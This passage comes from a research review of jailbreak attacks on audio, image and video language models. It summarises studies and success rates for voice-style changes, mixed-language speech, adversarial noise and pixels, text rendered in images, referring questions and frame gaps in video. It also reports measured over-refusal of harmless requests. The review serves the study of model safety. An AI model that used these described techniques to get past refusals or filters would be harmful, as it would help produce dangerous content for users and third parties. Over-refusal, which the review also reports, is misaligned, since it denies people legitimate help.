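Changing the voice had the highest success rate, but the story attack took about a fifth of the time per success. Plain requests also take fairly little time per success, although they probably work only on the requests that models refuse least reliably. An attacker who wants one particular answer may therefore have to use a slower method. Peng and colleagues found a similar trade-off between speed and success rate. Attacks that took about ten seconds reached success rates of around 40%, while rates above 60% typically took at least 100 seconds.

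In the comparison, the acoustic and signal attacks get 20 chances and the semantic attacks get one. Feng and colleagues also let the voice attack change the spoken language, which means translating the request, so the attack's 45.8% success rate is not due to tone or accent alone.

### Persuasion and stories read aloud

In the last section's experiments, written jailbreaks lost some of their effect when spoken, but in JALMBench the persuasion method, PAP, did slightly better in speech. Averaged over the twelve models, it succeeded for 86.3% of requests in writing and 90.4% in speech. Peng and colleagues tried 40 versions of each request, however, and counted the request as a success if any version worked. With both rates this close to 100%, a moderate difference between writing and speech on a single try might not show.

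Their test of DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction, is more informative because it used a single template. The overall success rate fell from 36.8% in writing to 21.8% in speech. However, it rose for the two commercial models, from 2.0% to 24.8% for GPT-4o audio and from 15.0% to 31.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For SALMONN, it fell from 68.3% to 1.6%.

The commercial models may have learned to recognise this well-known template in writing but not in speech. SALMONN probably could not follow a long spoken story. If so, refusal carried over worst in the models that understood speech best, and the lower average gives a false impression of safety.

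### Changing the voice but not the words

In *StyleBreak*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied whether a speaker's emotion, age and gender affect refusal. They voiced 200 harmful requests with a synthesiser that can imitate the style of a reference recording. With the words unchanged, emotional voices raised attack success by an average of 9.1% (apparently percentage points) across four open models. Elderly voices succeeded 13.3% more often than children's, and men's voices 8.3% more often than women's.

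The full StyleBreak method also rewrites the request in emotional language, so its main results reflect changes in both wording and voice. The steps are also tested separately, on 50 other requests with three tries each.

| Form of the request | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, original words | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Spoken, original words | 10.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
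| Typed, emotional words | 8.9% | 4.1% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Spoken, emotional words | 15.3% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Spoken, emotional words, random voice styles | 17.2% | 9.6% | 35.1% | 14.8% |
| Spoken, emotional words, voice style chosen for each request | 30.5% | 22.2% | 37.8% | 16.9% |

Random voice styles added 1.9 and 2.6 points for the two Qwen models, but 14.6 for MERaLiON and 9.4 for Ultravox. For the Qwen models, most of the gain came from a small network trained to choose a style for each request.

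This may explain why JALMBench found that voice had almost no effect. Across its twelve models, the average success rate was 23.5% with a male voice, 23.4% with a female one, and between 22.1% and 24.5% with British, Indian and Australian accents. Li and colleagues found that the most effective style differs from one request to the next. A new voice can therefore turn some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals without changing the average, and an attacker who tries many voices benefits from every refusal that becomes an answer.

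Averages across models also hide large changes in individual models. In JALMBench, a British accent lowered SALMONN's rate from 38.6% to 19.1% and raised Spirit LM's from 27.2% to 39.8%. The studies also used different voices and judges, which could explain part of their disagreement over gender.

Ordinary sound edits also have mixed effects. Cheng and colleagues applied 20 edits one at a time, including changes to speed, pitch and volume, background noise, and imitations of celebrities' voices. Machine noise raised the success rate for the larger SALMONN model by 28.6 points on explicit questions. Crowd noise lowered Qwen2-Audio's rate by 7.7 points. No edit changed GPT-4o's rate by more than 1.7 points.

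The team then applied 32 combinations of edits to each of 262 recordings and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate rose from 0.7% to 8.4% on GPT-4o, from 13.3% to 48.8% on Qwen2-Audio and from 3.4% to 47.7% on VITA-1.5. These increases partly reflect the number of tries. If each try on GPT-4o had an independent 0.7% chance of success, about 20% of requests would succeed at least once in 32 tries. The team did not play the unedited recordings 32 times, so the results do not show how much the edits contributed.

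### Mixed languages

Many people switch between languages within a sentence, and refusal training contains few examples of this. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) translated 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from English into French, German, Italian and Spanish, then made versions that mixed two languages, covering all ten pairs of the five. Native speakers checked the translations and the synthetic recordings. GPT-4.1 sorted nine models' replies into refusals, harmful replies and deflections, which neither refuse nor address the request.

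| Harmful spoken request | Refusal | Deflection | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| English mixed with another language | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

Mixing in English made little difference, but mixing two other languages lowered the refusal rate by almost 12 percentage points. About three fifths of the lost refusals became deflections and the rest became harmful replies. The harmful-reply rate also rose in commercial models, from 6.8% to 16.8% for GPT-4o audio and from 2.7% to 7.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

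The team also inserted nonsense words around the terms that made a request harmful. When these words made the request 50% longer, harmful replies across all language settings rose from 18.4% to 24.6%, and deflections rose from 5.4% to 11.9%. The models rarely interpreted the nonsense words as harmful. Ceccatelli and colleagues think the models stopped recognising the dangerous terms but still understood enough of the sentence to comply.

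### Noise computed from the weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute audio noise that jailbreaks it, using the same approach as the jailbreak images described earlier. JALMBench tested one such method, AdvWave, on three open models. The success rate rose from 58.9% to 88.2% for LLaMA-Omni, from 7.3% to 82.9% for Qwen2-Audio and from 20.7% to 72.4% for SpeechGPT. JALMBench switched off the part of the method that disguises the noise as everyday sound, because it lowers the success rate. The recordings might therefore sound strange to a listener.

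The version of AdvWave that doesn't need the target model's weights produced JALMBench's highest average, 96.2%. A language model rewrites the request for up to 30 rounds, using the target's replies as feedback, and a synthesiser reads out the result without any computed noise. The 96.2% is mainly evidence that repeated rewording works in speech, although Peng and colleagues present it as evidence of weakness to manipulated audio.

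The researchers in the JALMBench test made each set of noise for a model whose weights they had, so the results do not show that it would work on a closed product. Computed images mostly failed on models they were not made for. Feng and colleagues cite newer methods that aim to make computed sound work better on other models or survive playback through a loudspeaker, but they did not test any attack that needs the weights.

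### Refusing, or failing to understand

A model that misinterprets a harmful spoken request may return nothing, answer a different question or repeat the words it detected. These outputs are harmless, but they do not show that the model would refuse the request if it interpreted it correctly. Phrase matching usually miscounts them as successful attacks because they contain no refusal wording.

StyleBreak's results show that a model can avoid refusing and still give no harmful answer. Ultravox's replies to 96% of plain spoken requests were not refusals, but a classifier found a direct answer in only 4%. With the full method, the figures were 100% and 16.9%. The gap arose because Ultravox often agreed to help without giving any harmful content. With SSJ, the spelling attack from the last section, MERaLiON never refused but answered only 8% of requests. Li and colleagues report that models often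 just repeated the spelled-out prompt.

Testing models on harmless requests helps to detect refusals that do not depend on recognising harm. The next table uses SpeechJBB's results, averaged over all languages and mixtures. Youden's *J* is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points. The last column gives accuracy at transcribing speech in the five languages.

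| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference | Transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 86.6% | 10.8% | 75.8 | 87.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.4% | 21.5% | 72.9 | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.0% | 19.0% | 69.0 | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 81.1% | 17.5% | 63.6 | 95.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 66.0% | 15.5% | 50.5 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3n | 89.1% | 45.6% | 43.5 | 94.0% |
| Voxtral | 44.9% | 7.2% | 37.7 | 63.2% |
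| Audio Flamingo 3 | 57.9% | 29.3% | 28.6 | 80.3% |
| SALMONN | 78.1% | 65.0% | 13.1 | 3.8% |

Gemma 3n refused more harmful requests than any model except Gemini, but it also refused nearly half of the harmless ones. Some of these refusals may have been empty replies, which Ceccatelli and colleagues counted as refusals. On a separate test of spoken maths problems, Gemma 3n gave no answer 91% of the time.

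SALMONN barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Its rate of harmful replies was 10.7% when languages were mixed and 24.8% with one language, probably because it understood mixed speech less well rather than because it was safer. It did understand some meaning, since it sorted 54% of recordings correctly into seven topics despite its very low transcription score.

Voxtral, by contrast, understood speech well enough to refuse far more often than it did. It answered 73% of the spoken maths problems correctly and transcribed English with 95% accuracy, but it gave harmful replies to 47% of harmful requests in a single language.

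The rise in harmful replies to mixed-language speech is harder to classify. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that misunderstanding cannot explain it, because a model that does not understand a request cannot give a relevant harmful answer. The models did understand mixed speech less well, since they answered 70.9% of harmless requests in one language but only 55.7% of those that mixed two languages other than English. Poorer understanding alone should have reduced harmful replies.

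This is a good argument against complete misunderstanding, but a model could still understand the topic and miss the word that should have triggered a refusal. The experiment with invented words suggests that this happens. The judge was also less reliable on speech that mixed two languages other than English, where it agreed with human raters on 76.7% of replies. Most disagreements were about whether a reply was a deflection or a harmful answer, and the judge almost never confused a refusal with a harmful answer. The fall in refusals is therefore more certain than the 4.5-point rise in harmful replies.

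Comprehension problems probably also affected JALMBench's plain test. Harmful requests succeeded less often in speech than in writing with SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the models' poor performance with audio, not to better refusal. They attribute LLaMA-Omni's results to safety training that did not cover audio. Harmful and harmless recordings produced almost indistinguishable activity in its last layer, although the same requests in writing produced clearly different activity. In Qwen2-Audio, harmful and harmless recordings did produce different activity, and harmful requests succeeded at nearly the same rate in speech and writing.

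### From research models to voice products

The commercial models in these tests usually resisted plain requests better than the open ones. In JALMBench, spoken requests succeeded 3.3% of the time with GPT-4o audio and 5.7% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with an average of 24.9% for the ten open models. In SpeechJBB, the rate of harmful replies averaged 7.9% for the two commercial models and 21.3% for the seven open ones. A success rate from an open model is therefore a poor estimate for a commercial product.

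Types of attack carry over between models better than their success rates do. With 40 tries, spoken persuasion succeeded for 82.9% of requests to GPT-4o audio and 83.7% of those to Gemini 2.0 Flash. StyleBreak's voice choices, learned on Qwen2-Audio, raised success against GPT-4o by 2.1% to 9.5%, depending on the attack they were combined with. These commercial models are no longer current, and OpenAI has since replaced the models behind ChatGPT's voice mode with ones that scored much better on its own tests of spoken illicit requests.

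A voice product may also have live filters. For GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI ran a text classifier on transcripts of both the user's speech and the model's reply, and blocked the reply in some severe categories. As in a cascaded system, the transcript omits accent and emotion, but transcription errors can cause the filter to misclassify speech. A harmful reply in the product's own clear voice should be easier to transcribe than a user's unclear or mixed-language speech.

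Filters that check a model's replies stop some attacks much better than others. When Peng and colleagues added one called Llama Guard, the success rate of plain spoken requests fell from 21.5% to 0.4%, but the success rate with 40 tries at persuasion fell only from 90.4% to 82.1%. Live filters can also interrupt harmless conversations. A different filter, which OpenAI used to keep GPT-4o to approved voices, unnecessarily cut off some conversations in languages other than English.

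Attacks that need many tries are less practical against a live product, because the company can limit requests or lock an account, as Meta did in the McGill audit. In JALMBench, the success rate of attacks on SpeechGPT rose from 20.7% to 81.3% when the researchers could try 600 edited versions of each recording. That many attempts would be conspicuous in a consumer app, unlike an attack that uses a single spoken story.

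The use of synthetic voices seems to be a smaller limitation than the lack of conversation. When six people recorded some of JALMBench's requests, the requests succeeded 21.5% of the time on average, compared with 22.1% for the synthetic voice in the same table. But these speakers read prepared requests one at a time, whereas a user of a voice product can interrupt the model, hesitate, or build up to a harmful request over several minutes. Feng and colleagues caution that their results do not cover live systems in which both sides can speak at once.

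## Refusal of requests that contain images

Attackers can use images in three main ways to get harmful requests past a chatbot that learned from text to refuse them. They can write the harmful words in the picture, ask a harmless-looking question that refers to something the picture shows, or compute changes to the pixels that make a harmful reply more likely. The first studies of all three methods date from 2023 and mostly used open models that are now obsolete.

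### Harmful words shown as a picture

A user can photograph a handwritten request for help forging a prescription and type only a polite instruction to deal with it. The typed text then contains nothing to refuse. A model that reads text in images well can recover the harmful words, but Lee, Cho and colleagues warn that it may examine them less closely than typed words.

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) compared typing 500 harmful questions on ten topics with showing each request as writing in a picture. With each picture, they typed a neutral instruction to complete what it showed. They tried each question five times on six open models, read the replies themselves and counted the attack as successful if any of the five replies was harmful. The average success rate was 44.8% for typed questions and 82.5% for pictures.

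The rise was large for a MiniGPT-4 model built on Llama 2, from 23.8% to 82.6%. A version built on Vicuna 13B barely changed, from 83.4% to 85.2%, because it refused few requests to begin with. CogVLM's rate rose most, from 8.2% to 87.0%, but it started low less because the model refused than because it often answered typed questions by saying that the image did not mention the subject, although there was no image.

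A smaller experiment with 50 questions separated the effect of the picture from that of the wording. Typed entirely as text, the attack succeeded for 60% of questions on LLaVA, 30% on MiniGPT-4 and none on CogVLM. With the harmful part in a picture, the rates were 92%, 90% and 82%. A picture of the original question, with a typed request to answer it, succeeded only 0%, 26% and 4% of the time. Moving the words into a picture was therefore not enough, and the attack also needed a task that gave the model something to complete.

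Gong and colleagues then compared the models' last-layer activity. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when typed but overlapped when presented as images. This fits the evidence described earlier that images can obscure a model's signal that a request is dangerous. CogVLM did not separate the two kinds of question in either form.

GPT-4V had an extra safety tool that checked images for harmful text. The attack succeeded for 34% of questions, compared with 18% for typed questions. When the team spread the key words across several images, so that no single image contained a harmful phrase, the rate rose to 70%. The tool had probably stopped many attacks that the model would not have refused.

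### Questions that refer to the picture

In *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the typed question leaves out the dangerous word and refers to the picture instead, for example by asking how to make "this product". The benchmark has 1,680 questions on 13 topics. Each comes with three pictures: a generated scene, the missing phrase shown as text, and both together.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average success rate was 41.0% with the original typed questions and 72.1% with the combined pictures. But the model seldom refused even typed questions on five of the topics, including legal advice and political lobbying. The last column averages the other eight topics, which include fraud, malware and physical harm.

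| Form of the request | All 13 topics | Eight plainly harmful topics |
|---|---|---|
| Typed in full | 41.0% | 11.4% |
| With a generated scene | 45.4% | 16.1% |
| With the phrase as writing | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| With both | 72.1% | 55.6% |

Nearly all of the rise came from writing, so the result is mostly further evidence about the first kind of attack. A generated scene works only if it depicts the right thing and the model recognises it. On malware and pornography, the scenes succeeded less often than typed questions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also found that some of the 12 models they tested looked safe only because they misread the picture or described it instead of answering.

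The team proposes that a relevant picture weakens refusals because it engages the part of the model that links vision to language, which developers usually train without refusals. In a preliminary test, harmful typed questions paired with an unrelated picture drew unsafe replies about 5.1% of the time for illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech, and far more often with a relevant picture. But in Liu, Shang and colleagues' later test of the same model, more than half the questions drew unsafe replies when paired with a blank image. The two tests used different questions and judges, but relevance cannot be the whole explanation.

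### Pixels altered by computation

The third kind of attack leaves the harmful request in plain text and adds a picture that may look ordinary to a person. The attacker has chosen the picture's pixel values to favour a harmful continuation over a refusal. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) used the method described earlier to compute an image that made 66 hateful sentences as likely as possible. The image also made MiniGPT-4 comply with requests unrelated to those sentences. The team paired it with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten replies to each and checked them by hand. For comparison, they computed a text string with the same objective and the same number of tokens as the image.

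| Added to the request | Attacks on social groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Computed picture, small changes only | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Computed picture, no limit on changes | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Computed text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

Images are easier to optimise than text because pixel values vary almost continuously, so an optimiser can adjust all of them at once towards its objective. It can change text only by swapping whole tokens. The text search took about 12 times as much computing as the image search and still met the objective less well. Qi, Henderson and colleagues caution that better search methods for text might narrow the gap.

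A comparison in *FORCE* (2025) suggests that the gap narrowed, at least for some models. Computed text worked better than the paper's computed images on LLaVA-1.6 (74% against 69%) and Llama 3.2 Vision (13% against 2%). Images worked better on InstructBLIP (92% against 53%), Idefics3 (64% against 34%) and Qwen2.5-VL (11% against 5%). The text came from an attack on Mistral 7B, and the LLaVA model also uses a Mistral language model, which probably helped the text there. Neither method worked well on Llama 3.2 Vision or Qwen2.5-VL, and computed images also mostly failed to transfer in the tests described earlier.

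### The founding tests on models of 2025 and 2026

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested the older attacks on six recent models, using requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful behaviours. Three judge models voted on each reply, and the team counted only full compliance as a success. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one of five tries succeeded.

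| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL 32B | Qwen3-VL 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 45.9% | 3.8% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 11.3% | 49.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench, writing | 5.0% | 5.7% | 11.9% | 5.0% | 37.7% | 33.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated scene | 6.3% | 10.8% | 22.2% | 7.6% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 11.5% | 6.1% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 60.8% | 44.6% |

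FigStep's success rate averages 21.7% here, compared with 82.5% on the models of 2023. Both figures allow five tries, but the questions and judges differ, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Despite the lower average, FigStep still works nearly half the time on two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted typographic attacks in the MM-SafetyBench style but not the FigStep style, while Qwen3-VL 32B resisted only the FigStep style. A low score on one typographic attack is therefore poor evidence of resistance to another.

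On all six models, attacks that use generated scenes work better than those that use pictures of text, the opposite of the result for LLaVA. Developers may have trained their models on pictures of text, a known problem since 2023. Newer models are also likely to recognise what a scene depicts, which makes the scene attacks more effective. The table has no results for plain typed requests, so it does not show how much the pictures added to the attacks' success.

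### Harm from two harmless parts

The danger in FigStep and MM-SafetyBench is mainly in the image, according to *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Refusal is harder when neither the image nor the text is dangerous alone. For example, a photo of a bleach container is harmless, and so is the question "Should I drink this?", but answering yes to the two together could kill someone.

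That example comes from the jailbreak benchmark of MLCommons, an industry and research consortium. As Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILuminate Security*, its image track uses 400 English prompts made from 200 pictures. With each picture, the user either asks whether to do something or announces a plan to do it. The testers first send the prompts unchanged, then alter the text or picture with known jailbreak techniques, and calculate

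resilience gap = safe replies before the attack − safe replies under attack.

The benchmark counts safe replies instead of refusals, which suits these prompts because the best answer to the bleach question is a clear warning. The gap doesn't measure overall safety, because a model with a larger gap can still be safer in both conditions. For example, a hypothetical model whose rate of safe replies falls from 95% to 75% has a gap of 20 points, while one that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of 5.

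MLCommons reports that all 39 models it tested scored worse under attack than without it. That total combines the text and image tracks, so it doesn't show that models are weaker on images. The tracks also use different prompts, and the text track covers 12 kinds of harm while the image track covers five. In the October 2025 version, MLCommons tested only open-weight models and did not name them, and Goel and colleagues describe the image track as a trial of the method. MLCommons' whole family of benchmarks has 59,624 test prompts but only 477 test images, according to its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

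In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) paired text with pictures and varied how openly each expressed harm. Across the 3,801 pairs, the text was explicit, euphemistic or harmless, and the picture was harmful with writing, harmful without writing, or neutral. They kept only 430 pairs from MM-SafetyBench because many of its pictures did not convey the dangerous intent. Among 17 models, the rate of harmful replies ranged from 11.3% for Qwen3-VL 235B to 55.6% for DeepSeek-VL2, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 11.9% and Gemini 3 Pro at 34.4%.

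Refusals generally fell as the text became less explicit. But pairing harmless text with a neutral picture did not consistently produce the fewest refusals, and harm seemed to peak when harmless text came with a picture of something dangerous. This is probably because models often misunderstood the hardest case, in which both the text and the picture were harmless. With harmless text, the share of relevant replies fell from 93% for openly harmful pictures to 50.8% for neutral ones, so some of the apparent safety in the hardest case was due to misunderstanding.

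In three comparisons, models gave harmful replies more often when they reasoned in writing first: the rate rose from 11.3% to 15.3% for Qwen3-VL 235B, from 12.8% to 14.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 14.7% to 43.7% for an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model working hard on the puzzle gives less attention to whether it should solve it. Three comparisons are not many, though, and the audio models described earlier sometimes stopped because of their reasoning.

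A test can also seem to require both the image and the text when one is enough. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) examined MOSSBench, using photographs that each appear with a harmless and a harmful request. Even after a blank grey image replaced every photograph, a simple classifier reading a model's activity told the two kinds of request apart almost perfectly (0.96 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing), so the text alone was enough. The image alone can be enough in a set such as MSSBench, which has 1,960 pairs split evenly between safe and unsafe pictures, according to *SafeRI* (2026). If each picture is always labelled safe or always labelled unsafe, the model can ignore the question.

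As a remedy, the paper on shortcuts proposes pairing every image with every question. For example, four pairs might combine a photo of an ordinary bath and one of a bath with a plugged-in heater balanced on its edge with a question about what the photo shows and one about whether to get in. Only the heater photo with the "get in" question is dangerous. A rule based only on the text must score both "get in" pairs alike, and a rule based only on the picture must score both heater pairs alike, so neither can rank the dangerous pair first more than half the time.

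### Refusing because of the picture

The opposite error is to refuse a harmless request because the picture looks alarming. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) includes pictures that contain a harmful written question, but the typed request is only to describe the image. These pictures resemble FigStep's, but the user has not asked the model to answer the question. A content moderator or a worried parent might make such a request.

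GPT-4.1 and some other models refused to describe one picture that contained writing because they treated the writing as an instruction. When the writing was about self-harm, most models gave a safe completion, while GPT-4.1 and Llama refused and the Qwen models revealed too much. When a picture contained a request for incest-related content, most models refused outright, but GPT-5 answered directly. These individual cases don't establish rates, but they show why a developer cannot fix over-refusal simply by making a model describe everything it sees.

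Even a picture with no content can change refusal. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) added a blank image to harmful and harmless requests from OR-Bench and analysed the results with signal detection theory, which separates a model's ability to tell the two apart from its readiness to refuse. If *H* is the share of harmful requests refused, *F* the share of harmless ones refused, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, the usual formulas are

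ability = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and threshold = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2.

Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones when the requests have no image, and 93% and 31% when they have one. With an image, its threshold for refusing falls from 0 to about −0.5, so it refuses more requests of both kinds, but its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones stays at about 2.

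The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of 22 model settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. The threshold moved even when the image came after the request, where it could not have changed how the model represented the request's words. In most of the models tested, preventing later positions from using the image removed some or all of the shift. The image therefore seems to affect the decision to refuse. A stricter threshold could help explain why GPT-4o refused so many image prompts in Ford and colleagues' test.

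Phrase matching can also overstate over-refusal. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) treats its refusal rates on VLGuard's harmless questions as upper limits, because the standard detector's list of refusal phrases includes "self-care" and "harm reduction", which can appear in helpful answers.

### Whether images are the weak point

Attackers turned to images and sound partly because filters were getting better at catching written jailbreaks, according to *Beyond Text* (2025). In its tests, altered inputs succeeded more than 75% of the time on models where text attacks had a success rate near 0%, and spreading key words over images succeeded up to 89% of the time on versions of Llama 4. These results show that refusal in text does not guarantee refusal with images, but showing that models are more vulnerable to images than to text would require testing written requests that were disguised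 equally well.

Azulay and colleagues built written and pictured versions of four attacks and compared them. One attack puts the request in code and supplies a key. Two replace the harmful thing with something innocent and rely on context to reveal it. The replacement appears as an object in a scene in one, and as a word on something like a book cover in the other. The last attack hides each harmful idea in a riddle. Each cell gives the success rate for the written version, then the pictured one. Both replacement attacks share one written version.

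| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL 32B | Qwen3-VL 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10.7 / 40.9% | 5.7 / 8.2% | 89.3 / 97.5% | 15.1 / 14.5% | 84.9 / 87.4% | 86.8 / 86.2% |
| Replaced object | 8.1 / 4.1% | 16.9 / 11.5% | 58.8 / 52.0% | 19.0 / 45.6% | 39.0 / 41.1% | 29.5 / 35.6% |
| Replaced word | 8.1 / 12.9% | 16.9 / 14.4% | 58.8 / 32.8% | 19.0 / 48.6% | 39.0 / 58.1% | 29.5 / 51.5% |
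| Riddle | 39.6 / 13.8% | 24.5 / 13.2% | 67.9 / 52.2% | – / 6.3% | 62.3 / 38.4% | 51.6 / 29.6% |

The written version of an attack succeeded more often than the pictured version in 12 of the 23 comparisons, and the pictured version succeeded more often in the other 11. The paper's abstract highlights the code attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, where the pictured version succeeded nearly four times as often, but no other model had a similar gap for that attack. Pictures were clearly more effective against Gemini 3.1 Pro in both replacement attacks, while text was more effective against every model tested with a riddle in both forms. The evidence suggests that particular models are vulnerable to particular pictured attacks, but not that images are the weak point in general.

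The choice of requests can bias a comparison between text and images. When Gong and colleagues compared FigStep, an image-based jailbreak, with five written ones, they used 150 questions on which plain typed requests had never succeeded. FigStep had a higher success rate than the written jailbreaks on all three topics. On illegal activity, for example, it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 52% for the best written jailbreak. But choosing questions that were strongly refused in text favours the image attack, just as choosing prompts that an old version failed favours the new version. A fair test sends every request in both forms, keeps all of them in the results and allows the same number of tries for each form.

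The model's age also matters, both because developers have added refusal training and because newer models may interpret images better. Judges marked many failed picture-riddle attacks as misunderstandings by the model, and Azulay and colleagues expect such attacks to become more effective as image interpretation improves. A new version could then refuse less often when shown the same pictures, even if its training had not weakened refusal.

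## Refusal of requests that contain video or several inputs at once

A video can contain everything that makes refusal difficult with images, including writing, dangerous objects and altered pixels, and its meaning can also depend on the order of its frames. Footage of someone leaving a parcel at a door shows a delivery, but the same frames in reverse look like a theft. Many videos also have a soundtrack, which only models that accept audio can use.

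A video also usually takes up far more tokens than the question that comes with it. Most models take only a few still frames at regular intervals, often 8, 16 or 32. An image encoder divides each frame into a grid and produces a vector, or visual token, for each cell. Many models then merge neighbouring tokens. If a model reduces each frame's grid from 14 by 14 to 7 by 7, sixteen frames go from 3,136 tokens to 784, compared with about 20 for a short question.

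### Harm that falls between frames

Sampling frames from a video can remove harmful content before the model has a chance to refuse. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a two-minute video from which a model takes 16 frames, one every eight seconds. A four-second clip that a person watching would notice can fall entirely between two of those frames, so the model never receives it.

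The team tested five open models from 2024 on 200 ordinary videos to which they had added violent, criminal or pornographic footage. The footage replaced four seconds of the video, appeared in a corner at a fifth of the frame's height and width, or covered every frame at 50% opacity. The team then asked the models whether the video contained that kind of material. The table shows how often the models wrongly answered no.

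| Added footage | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-second clip | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Small picture in the corner | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Transparent overlay | 93% | 82% | 93% |

Gaps between frames cannot explain most of these omissions. With frames eight seconds apart, a four-second clip at a random point would avoid every sampled frame only half the time, yet the models missed about 97% of the clips. They also missed 89% of the overlays, which were in every frame. Cao and colleagues also blame the merging of tokens, which blurs small details, and the language model, which they say gives too little weight to images. They support the second explanation with a test in which a classifier using the output of one model's image encoder recognised harmful videos much more often than the full model did.

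However, a model that answers no to nearly every question of this kind would also score close to 100%. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B answered no for every video with an inserted clip or an overlay. Some correct answers were also poorly grounded in the video. When asked for the time of a crime in a video lasting under two minutes, the model placed it in the 59th minute.

The study measured whether models noticed harm, which can affect whether they refuse. If a user asks for help copying what someone does in a video, a model that misses the dangerous part has no reason to refuse or add a warning.

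### A harmless-sounding question about harmful footage

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video-SafetyBench*, tested how models respond when the harmful content is in the video and the question sounds innocent. They generated 1,132 ten-second videos, which people checked, and wrote two questions for each. One question states the harmful aim openly, and the other replaces the harmful words with a reference to the video, such as "the device shown in the video".

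A judge model scored the replies of 24 models from 1 to 5. Instead of using the judge's single most likely score, the team weighted each score *k* by the probability *p*(*k*) that the judge gave it:

score = Σ *k* × *p*(*k*).

If the judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 2, the result is 3.2. The team counted anything above 2.85 as a successful attack, because that threshold best matched human labels. The method's labels matched people's on 91% of replies, compared with 76.5% for a search for refusal phrases.

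In all 24 models, attacks succeeded more often with the harmless-sounding question than with the openly harmful one, with average success rates of 67.2% and 39.1%. The results also allow four comparisons between an older and a newer version of similar size.

| Older → newer version | Openly harmful question | Harmless-sounding question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B → Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 51.3% → 35.2% | 78.9% → 68.7% |
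| Qwen2-VL 72B → Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 44.6% → 41.3% | 83.3% → 74.0% |
| InternVL2 8B → InternVL2.5 8B | 33.2% → 29.5% | 78.0% → 67.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet → 3.7 Sonnet | 7.8% → 7.9% | 19.9% → 23.8% |

The three open models improved on both kinds of question. Claude was much safer than any of them, but its newer version did slightly worse on harmless-sounding questions. The attack succeeded on about 44 more videos, which would be a significant change under McNemar's test unless the two versions failed on almost entirely different videos. A developer who tested only openly harmful questions would have found no change. The change also varied by topic, with the attack's success rate against Claude falling from 29.2% to 16.7% for defamation and rising from 8.0% to 19.0% for weapons that can kill indiscriminately.

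*Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 models and 6,955 videos. When asked to describe pornographic, violent, hateful or self-harm videos, Claude 4 Sonnet refused 73.9% of the time, up from 64.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But across four jailbreak methods, including FigStep and MM-SafetyBench pictures turned into videos, Claude 4 Sonnet refused 58.4% of the time, down from 78.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

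Safe partial answers probably do not explain the whole fall in refusals, because a judge model's separate safety score for the jailbreak replies also dropped, from 97.4 to 82.5. The refusal rates may also be too high, because the team counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, including "please note", which can easily appear in a reply that complies.

Attacks can also succeed more often when the model receives more video frames. When Liu and colleagues increased the input to Qwen2.5-VL 72B from one frame to 64, the attack success rate for harmless-sounding questions rose from 66.9% to 77.2%. The extra frames might weaken refusal, or they might help the model identify what the question refers to. The second explanation fits LLaVA-Video 72B less well, because its rate rose from 52.0% to 72.0% on openly harmful questions, which it could understand without the video.

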